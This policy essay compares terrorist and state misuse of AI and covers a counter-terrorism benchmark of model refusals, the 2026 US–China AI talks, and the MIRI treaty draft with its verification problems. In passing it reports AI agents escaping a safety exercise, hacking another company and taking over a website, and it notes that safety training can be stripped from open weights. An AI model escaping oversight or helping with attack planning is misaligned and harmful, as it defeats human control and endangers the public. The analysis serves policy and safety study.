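Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as working within both industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities. When one of them publishes a model's weights, the work of a state-backed industry becomes available to any individual, gang or terrorist group with enough computing power to run the model or enough money to use someone else's copy. Planners worried about China and planners worried about terrorists then have the same problem, although they see different dangers in it. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the intense argument in Washington that Moonshot's K3 set off about China's use of American technology. For counterterrorism, it matters little whether Moonshot distilled K3 from American models or developed it honestly, because terrorists can download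 the same model either way.

Chip controls help by delaying the models that Chinese companies publish, but they may also give those companies a reason to keep publishing. A developer with few chips cannot serve millions of foreign customers itself. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can run the model on their own American chips, and the developer gains users and influence without needing the hardware. This is a guess about motives, and it would be hard to separate this motive from other reasons for openness, such as attracting engineers.

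The policy analyst behind the K3 article also thinks that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable (Fedasiuk, 2026, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*). If that happens, small groups could lose access to the newest Chinese models without any American action. China's government would keep its access, so the change would not reduce the state threat. It would also not affect models already published.

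### How models respond to terrorist requests

A model with dangerous knowledge may still refuse to share it. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorist use of technology, tested this in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The models came from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and included Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek.

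The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in the pilot. Each test was one written question and one answer, and the tester did not argue with a refusal or try again. The questions came in three versions, in which the user openly intended harm, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The testers also ran equivalent web searches and judged how much the model's answer added to what a competent person could find that way.

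Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it in full. When the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection and planning operations, which suggests that developers prepared best for the most obvious questions.

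Two of the 27 models were altered versions whose safety training someone else had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. They raised the average only slightly. Even if every compliant answer from these two counted as meaningful help, the other 25 would still have helped about 27 per cent of the time, assuming every model gave the same number of answers.

Open models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude did best, along with Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese company MiniMax was close behind. A Chinese developer of open models can therefore train its model to refuse terrorists about as well as a leading American company can. But others can remove the safeguards from open weights, so MiniMax's score applies only to the model as published.

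The pilot probably understates how often a persistent user would get an answer, because real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. It is weaker evidence about attacks, since it graded the content of the answers, and people may fail to use good instructions, as many novices did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that violent people use AI tools, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

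Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before each release, try removing their own safeguards before publishing weights, and report the results. It knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a report. It also wants companies that host models to check customers who run altered versions at scale. The US government could require these checks of American cloud companies and perhaps, through export licences, of foreign data centres that buy American chips. It has no comparable power over how Moonshot or Z.ai tests a model before publishing it, so their testing and reporting depend on the companies themselves or on the Chinese government.

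## The US–China talks of 2026 and their first focus on non-state actors

Beijing has more influence than Washington over whether Moonshot or Z.ai tests a model for terrorist misuse before publishing it. Yet after one round in Geneva in May 2024, the two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Trump and Xi restarted the talks in 2026 and met three times by late November. An American official initially described the purpose as keeping AI away from non-state actors. The talks then expanded to cover AI accidents and the two countries' own armed forces, though officials said much more than either government put in writing.

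### Beijing, May: a protocol announced on television

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to disrupt financial markets, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest US banks to patch their software. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor.

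Bessent sounded less cooperative in the rest of the interview. He said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and doubted there would be any talks if China led (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He planned to start from "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them to the world.

Almost none of this was written down. The American fact sheet on the summit, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but not AI. It also commits both leaders to denying Iran a nuclear weapon and to denuclearising North Korea, so they were willing to put proliferation by states in writing. Five days after the interview, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a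 dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson talked about developing and governing AI and did not mention non-state actors.

### Why misuse by outsiders was the easy topic

American and Chinese scholars had already discussed the idea in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In the Brookings essays by participants, Zheng Lefeng wrote that the topic suits two rivals because an agreement to keep dangerous AI from third parties does not oblige either country to restrain its own development, and because both fear AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Leaders can also defend such an agreement at home. Qi Haotian wrote that preventing such harm is not a concession to a rival, and a speaker quoted by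 China Daily in June used nearly the same words.

Kyle Chan's three proposals show what this cooperation would involve.

- **Common safeguards.** Both countries would restrict what models can say about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Otherwise an attacker whom one country's models refuse can turn to the other's, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
- **Shared information on malicious users.** Each side would pass on what people had tried to do, example prompts and answers, and the groups probably involved.
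- **Hotlines.** If a group attacked one country and made the attack look as though it came from the other, officials could find out who was really responsible before anyone retaliated.

Sharing information on users would be hard. The most sophisticated attackers Anthropic reported in 2025 worked for the Chinese state, according to the company, and telling Beijing how it catches such groups would help them avoid detection. The two governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist, and an American company would not want to hand over an exiled Chinese dissident's account details. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks were likely to involve theft of intellectual property.

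Qi objected to a clean divide between state and non-state actors, and private companies complicate it further because they often operate under state regulation while serving non-state users. Chan's common safeguards would need the cooperation of firms such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which American agencies accused of industrial-scale distillation in September, the month of the summit. Qi drew a parallel with the networks that detect disease outbreaks, which include laboratories and private organisations, and proposed small first steps. Each country could adopt its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, regulators could exchange some technical information, and scholars could work through scenarios together.

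Michael O'Hanlon approved of Chan's measures but doubted that governments could enforce them as they enforce arms control treaties. Biological laboratories and computers have no large, distinctive footprint for inspectors to look for, and attempts to add verification to the biological weapons treaty have so far failed. His doubt applies best to small actors, because the data centres behind the largest AI models are easy to see, although an outsider cannot tell what they are computing. Two governments can therefore agree about misuse by terrorists more easily than they can police it, while a state's own AI program is easier to police than to agree about.

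The topic was also easy because the governments left out its most difficult parts. Chinese companies publish the weights of nearly all their models, so keeping capable AI from terrorists would eventually require China to restrict what they release. Chinese hospitals and banks would benefit from the defensive tools that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners, but the project included no Chinese institution, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended leaving both matters out of the talks. Washington could hardly demand limits on open models, since its own AI plan promotes them.

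### Washington, September: incidents of any kind

By September much of the worry was about AI systems misbehaving on their own. A Reuters article in ThePrint described a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website that spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for stricter regulation. Neither government welcomed these calls at first. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to help the United States.

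Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. He had expected the talks to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Washington proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. ThePrint's source added that Washington also wanted to raise distillation and the prospect of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. Both concerns are about a rival state and its companies, so the American agenda already went well beyond terrorists.

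After the visit, the two governments published almost identical passages on AI, saying they would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with another round in November, and open a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new name.

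Neither passage names an actor. During the talks, Xi came closer to Bessent's original subject when he suggested that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. That phrase could apply equally to a government or a terrorist group. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump resisted curbs on AI while Xi urged safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

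### What the incident channel could do

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that would cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. It would carry only technical information, and officials would use it routinely so that it still worked in an emergency. Other channels would handle hostile acts that one government attributes to the other.

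This division depends on knowing who is responsible, and victims often don't know at first. Anthropic has found that an attacker's skill no longer reliably shows whether a government is behind an operation. The channel would be most useful before anyone had attributed the attack, but officials would not yet know whether the channel covered it.

A hypothetical case shows why the technical information matters. Suppose AI agents disable a Chinese power company from servers in the United States, and Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. Washington would deny it either way, so a denial alone leaves the estimate at 40 per cent. Suppose also that an innocent government would produce convincing server records 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one could fake them 20 per cent of the time. If the records arrive, Beijing's estimate falls to about 14 per cent. If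 they do not, it rises to about 73 per cent. A channel that leads governments to expect evidence can therefore make a crisis worse when the evidence is missing.

An AI hotline also needs someone to answer it. An article on China-US Focus written after the Geneva talks said such a hotline was of "questionable value" because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that at least nine American agencies have something to contribute to overseeing advanced AI but none is clearly in charge, and that China has a similar problem with a different structure. Bessent and He are economic officials, but a report of stolen weights or an escaped model would need a quick response from people who understand hacking and AI.

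### Shenzhen, November: the states' own weapons

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the next round to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pre-release testing could reduce terrorist misuse, but it applies to the countries' own models.

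Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the day that new American chip controls took effect. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. They had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders took opposite positions on international rules.

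The most specific result came from Bessent, again on CNBC. The leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account rests on Bessent's remarks in the interview, which, as given by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, covered "any military decisions" in one clause and only "major military actions" in the next. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second.

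| Meeting | In writing | Only spoken or reported | Whose AI or conduct was the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China confirms a dialogue; the US fact sheet omits AI | Bessent's protocol | Non-state actors, according to Bessent |
| Washington, September | Both announce a dialogue and an incident channel | US wish to raise distillation and a future Chinese hacking model | Nobody named; in private, partly China |
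| Shenzhen, November | China calls for human control | Trump's guardrails; Bessent's rule for military decisions | The two countries' own armed forces |

By November the concern had moved from terrorists to states, but only on the question of who makes military decisions, which is the subject of Bessent's rule. The rule does not limit how capable an AI system either country may build, how much computing power it may use, or whether it may use AI to design weapons. It also had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

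### A technical exchange or limits on development

In July, after the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that officials should keep the talks modest. They wanted government experts to meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Their short list of topics covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt safeguards because it judged them worthwhile, not in exchange for concessions. Red lines might come later, once some trust existed.

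They blamed the failure of the Geneva talks partly on who attended. In their account, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists Chinese officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, alongside the diplomats. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the purposes also differed, with China treating the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship and Washington as a specialised channel for managing risk.

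Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also favoured tighter chip controls but agreed that the talks should leave them out. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went further and urged officials to discuss the speed of frontier development itself. The analyst Paul Triolo took a position between these, proposing that the governments define red lines for model theft, AI-enabled hacking, military escalation and misuse by third parties.

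The disagreement depends on which safeguards a country would adopt alone. If testing a model for weapons knowledge takes a developer a week and prevents an attack at home, the United States gains from it whatever China does. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach suits measures like this, and it spreads good methods without a negotiation. But a country that slows frontier model development alone gives up part of its lead. It might be willing to slow down if its rival did too, but two governments cannot arrange that by only exchanging information. Anyone who thinks the greatest danger comes from state programs therefore needs something closer to McGuire's version, however likely it is to succeed.

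MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested that each side might contact the other about urgent developments, and that leaders might issue parallel statements like the one on nuclear weapons. So far, the September channel and Bessent's account of Shenzhen are close to both of these modest forecasts. Neither leader visibly supported McGuire's constraints, and Trump openly opposed slowing down.

### Does the narrow topic lead to harder ones?

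Supporters of starting small expect working contacts to build enough trust to take up harder subjects. Qi wrote that repeated, limited cooperation creates habits that an ambitious first agreement cannot. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, similarly argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. Edelman, on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the unofficial dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

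The US and China may not have begun the cooperation against terrorist misuse of AI that was supposed to create trust between them. There is no public sign that they have shared a case of such misuse or agreed on a common safeguard. Their agenda did go from terrorists to military AI in six months of 2026, which on its face supports the idea that such cooperation builds trust, but the rogue agents and the alarm in the industry explain September's wider agenda at least as well. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons came six months after the failed Geneva talks, which suggests that leaders can affirm human control without much trust.

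Earlier US–China talks have a mixed record. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the two countries' regular talks on safety at sea as a model and conclude that such talks last when they are regular and narrow in scope and both sides find them useful. The safety talks began in 1998. China cancelled the 2022 round to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the talks resumed in 2024. In nearly three decades, they have not led to limits on either navy.

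Nuclear arms control is a more hopeful precedent. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their own missiles. Two things helped that the AI talks lack. Countries without the bomb insisted that the treaty commit the nuclear powers to negotiate about their own arsenals, and satellites could count missile silos. Even with these advantages, the missile agreement came four years after the treaty. If Anthropic is roughly right that AI could automate the work of large research teams by early 2027, a gradual approach may reach the hard subjects too late.

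O'Hanlon doubts that measures against small actors can succeed amid great-power rivalry, which implies that the talks might have to address that rivalry first. He ends his essay by urging China and Taiwan to find a workable settlement.

The opposite worry is that the narrow topic lets both governments avoid other topics. A leader under pressure to regulate AI can point to a dialogue and a hotline, though neither places any burden on developers. Trump provided some evidence of this in September, when he accepted the channel while saying that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead. But he had rejected a slowdown before the channel existed, so it is hard to argue that the channel displaced a stricter agreement. The worry will be more serious if a government is ready to discuss limits but the talks are spent on terrorism instead.

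## Treaty proposals that would restrict state programs

The talks between Washington and Beijing have so far not covered limits on how capable an AI system either country may build. Some people who think states are the main danger want a treaty that sets such limits. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

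### Why states could be the larger danger

Someone who mainly fears pathogens and power cuts can reasonably rank lone attackers and gangs high, but small groups cannot currently build superintelligence. By Epoch AI's count, about four-fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that on the current course a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, will build superintelligence first. They think between one and ten people might then control it.

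Nobody has the authority to shut down a great power's AI project the way a government can shut down a company. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a world with no central authority, in which each state builds up its own strength because it cannot count on help from others. They list military capabilities that advanced AI might provide, including ways to find submarines and mobile nuclear launchers, and missile defences that prevent retaliation. A government that expects its rival to get these first has reason to hurry and to hide its work. Governments can hide programs for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state AI facilities exist yet, but they think this may change as governments realise what is at stake.

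Suppose a government's leaders value winning an AI race at 100, living under a rival's dominance at 20 and a loss of control over AI at 0. They expect the rival to race whatever they do, with a 10 per cent chance that its AI escapes control. Holding back is then worth 18. Racing gives them an even chance of winning, so it is worth 60 if nobody loses control. They do better by racing unless the chance that someone loses control in the race exceeds 70 per cent. If both sides could stop, and each valued that at 50, both would prefer stopping once that chance passed about 17 per cent. The case for a treaty rests on the range between those figures, where each side would race on its own although both would prefer to stop.

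The result depends on how much the leaders fear coming second. If they valued life under the rival at 50, they would stop racing at a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The argument is also about AI more powerful than today's, so it does little to show whether a state or a gang is more likely to misuse a model that anyone can already download.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China and open to other states, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the coalition. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

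The proposals would limit computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They measure computation in floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training with 10²² operations or more, up to those limits | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
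| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Registration and monitoring |

An unregistered group with sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could train a small model of 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the top limit of 10²⁴, beyond which training would be forbidden. That limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

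Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the size limit and bring it into a declared site. They would list the chips by location and serial number, update the list every 90 days and announce any move 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. If inspectors could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chip factories would also be monitored, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

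Limits on computation alone would not work for long, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could do that in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training across scattered sites. Each government would set its own penalties, which must be proportionate but severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might explore treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

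A member that suspected cheating could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. If cheating continued, members could impose sanctions, seize chips, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, use military force against it. The other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it pursued superintelligence.

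These rules bind the two leading members, China and the United States, least. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block one on its own territory. The council also could not find either country in violation without that country's vote. However, any member with credible evidence may attack first and face the council's review later. Enforcement between the two powers would therefore depend on spying and the threat of sabotage, much as it does under MAIM. The treaty would add a numerical red line and routine mutual access to declared data centres, both of which MAIM's critics found missing.

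### Small groups under the same limits

The agreement's threshold of 16 chips is very low. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 starts at about 750 H100s, nearly 50 times as many. Running Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes at least 35 chips, so a gang that wanted to run it on its own hardware would need a cluster subject to inspection under the agreement. The sales records that might expose a hidden Chinese data centre would also show a cult buying five servers.

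The research restrictions could matter even more for small actors. In RAND's cost model, controls only delay these actors because prices keep falling. Scher and colleagues want to stop that fall by halting work on algorithms and chips. If a treaty froze the price in the earlier worked example after a year, at $25 million, the criminal group with $5 million to spend could never afford the capability. Without the treaty, the group could afford it 14 months after that point.

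The agreement would do much less to limit abilities that AI already has. People could keep running the open-weight models they have already downloaded. Removing a model's safety training usually takes far fewer than 10²² operations, so it would need no approval. An inspector who checks whether chips are training a model or answering questions would not notice a question about a pathogen. The draft also encourages specialised models for work such as drug discovery, and some of these could help someone design a weapon.

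Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to locate sites with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to search for those domestically, using sales records, police work and tips, so stopping small groups would depend on states being willing to police their own territory.

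For future capabilities, the choice between focusing on state programs and on non-state actors matters less if governments sign a treaty before a developer publishes a model that has those capabilities. Planners worried about what people can do with 2026 models would need DNA screening and patched software with or without a treaty.

### What inspectors could check

The rule on research is the hardest to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, listed 28 possible measures against three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, known developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and academics or poorly funded researchers who may act out of conviction. Scher expects the last group to make slow progress, if any, unless it finds an entirely new approach.

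| What a violator needs | How others might find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Satellites, power use, chip sales records | Small sites are hard to spot |
| New chips | Monitoring of the few advanced factories | China is building its own supply chain |
| A large training run on declared chips | Inspectors who read the code and rerun the work | Works only at declared sites |
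| Experiments with new methods | Whistleblowers, interviews, automated review of code | Many experiments need only a few chips |
| AI systems that do the research | Filters on what people ask the models to do | Works only if nearly all chips are under monitoring |

Research is harder to find than chips, because a new training method may be only a short piece of code. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the draft's registration limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

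Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone violating a treaty eventually has to test their ideas on more chips. If inspectors review the training code at every registered site, they may notice an undeclared method. Such reviews could catch a professor or a company that has to rent computing power, but not a government with its own hidden data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

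To detect hidden projects, Scher relies mainly on spies and whistleblowers. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for the informant's family. If each person in a secret project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent with 1,000 people, but only about 5 per cent with 50 people and AI systems doing the rest of the work.

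AI that can do research could undermine verification of a treaty. Until such AI exists, a secret project needs both rare experts and chips, but afterwards it needs little except chips. A government that cannot build such a system could steal one, and Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Such theft is a bigger problem for a treaty than for MAIM, because one stolen model could do the work of researchers in a hidden laboratory. Ideally, defences close to SL5 would be in place before governments sign, which means 2028 at the earliest.

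Scher's first proposed defence is to prevent anyone from building models that can do research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. Some labs are already trying to build such models, so a treaty signed in a few years might come too late to prevent it.

### The US bill and the Manchester Compact

Two other proposals from late 2026 are closer to practical politics, and neither would bind a foreign state program by force. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced closure.

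According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the September announcement referred to an incident where more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The immediate worry was an American company that had lost control of its own systems, rather than a terrorist or a foreign government.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar's bill also includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The bill's definition would therefore reach ordinary commercial products much sooner.

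The bill would have less effect abroad. American policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls, but Chinese developers could keep working in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. For someone who mainly fears foreign state programs, the bill makes sense only as a step towards a treaty. It would be a useful step, because a treaty like the one MIRI proposes needs each member to pass a similar law.

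Britain's proposal has a wider membership and far fewer obligations. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham wants to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. It has four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
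- independent experts check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The first three aims concern what developers build, and only the last mentions misuse by others. Burnham's main fear is AI that improves itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

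| | MIRI draft | US bill | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | A research institute's proposal | Not law | A British aim for 2027 |
| Whom it would bind | Member states and everyone in their territory, with threats against outsiders | People and organisations under American law | Governments that choose to join, and developers through them |
| Limit on capability | Yes, through computation and research | Yes, through a ban on superintelligence | None announced |
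| Penalty | From sanctions to military attack | Prison, closure of companies | None announced |

Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). It needs the United States and China to join (Krasodomski, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026), but their recent positions offer limited encouragement. In September all G20 members backed an American approach that prefers existing regulators to new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The Compact could still fit that approach, because existing bodies could do the independent checks, but a ban on superintelligence enforced by foreign inspectors could not.

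### Military demand and the need for force

The strongest objection to any such ban is that militaries want what it would forbid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

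The draft treaty would restrict militaries less than the objection suggests, because it covers general-purpose AI and leaves specialised systems mostly alone. A navy could probably go on training software to track submarines. That makes the treaty easier for generals to accept, but some of the weapons that frighten rivals would remain legal. The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to cheat.

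Past treaties give critics a second reason for doubt. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. The world has survived those failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could not survive a single failure of an AI treaty.

Supporters reply that inspectors can monitor chips, leaders share a fear of losing control of AI, and members can punish cheats. The values from the earlier illustration show how these work together. A government that keeps to the agreement gets 50. If it cheats while its rival complies, it gets 100 unless it is caught or loses control of its AI. The table gives the chance of detection needed to make cheating unattractive, assuming that a cheat caught in time is left with 40 after sanctions alone, or 20 if it also loses its AI program.

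| Leaders' estimate of the chance of losing control | Detection needed with sanctions alone | Detection needed if the cheat also loses its AI program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 57% |
| 30% | 67% | 40% |
| 60% | None | None |

If getting caught meant only a return to compliance, cheating would be worthwhile in the first two rows at any detection rate below 100 per cent. This supports the view that treaties fail without force, but force is not enough either. Only the heavier penalty would deter the secret project with 1,000 staff, which had a 63 per cent chance of exposure. Neither penalty would deter the one with 50 people and many AI systems, which had a 5 per cent chance. Leaders who thought disaster more likely than not would have no reason to cheat, so convincing leaders of the danger may prevent more cheating than adding inspectors.

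Abecassis, who worked on the MIRI draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why rivals might sign, but it is less helpful in explaining how they would stay together. Such coalitions usually face an outside enemy, while the danger here might be a project run by one of the members.

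The examples of force that Scher and colleagues cite, such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, also involve weaker states. These cases suggest that the United States and China together could stop a third country from building superintelligence, but they offer little evidence that either could safely do the same to the other.

According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on which the MIRI draft builds, makes a much fuller case that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now. Scher and colleagues argue for acting soon partly because untracked chips are spreading and partly because, once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everything people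 do with it. That requires much more intrusive monitoring than limits on training.

They also describe a gradual route that starts with steps short of a full treaty. One is a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven hacking. The promise would not require inspectors in data centres, but a breach would be difficult to prove because a government can hack through criminals and deny involvement.
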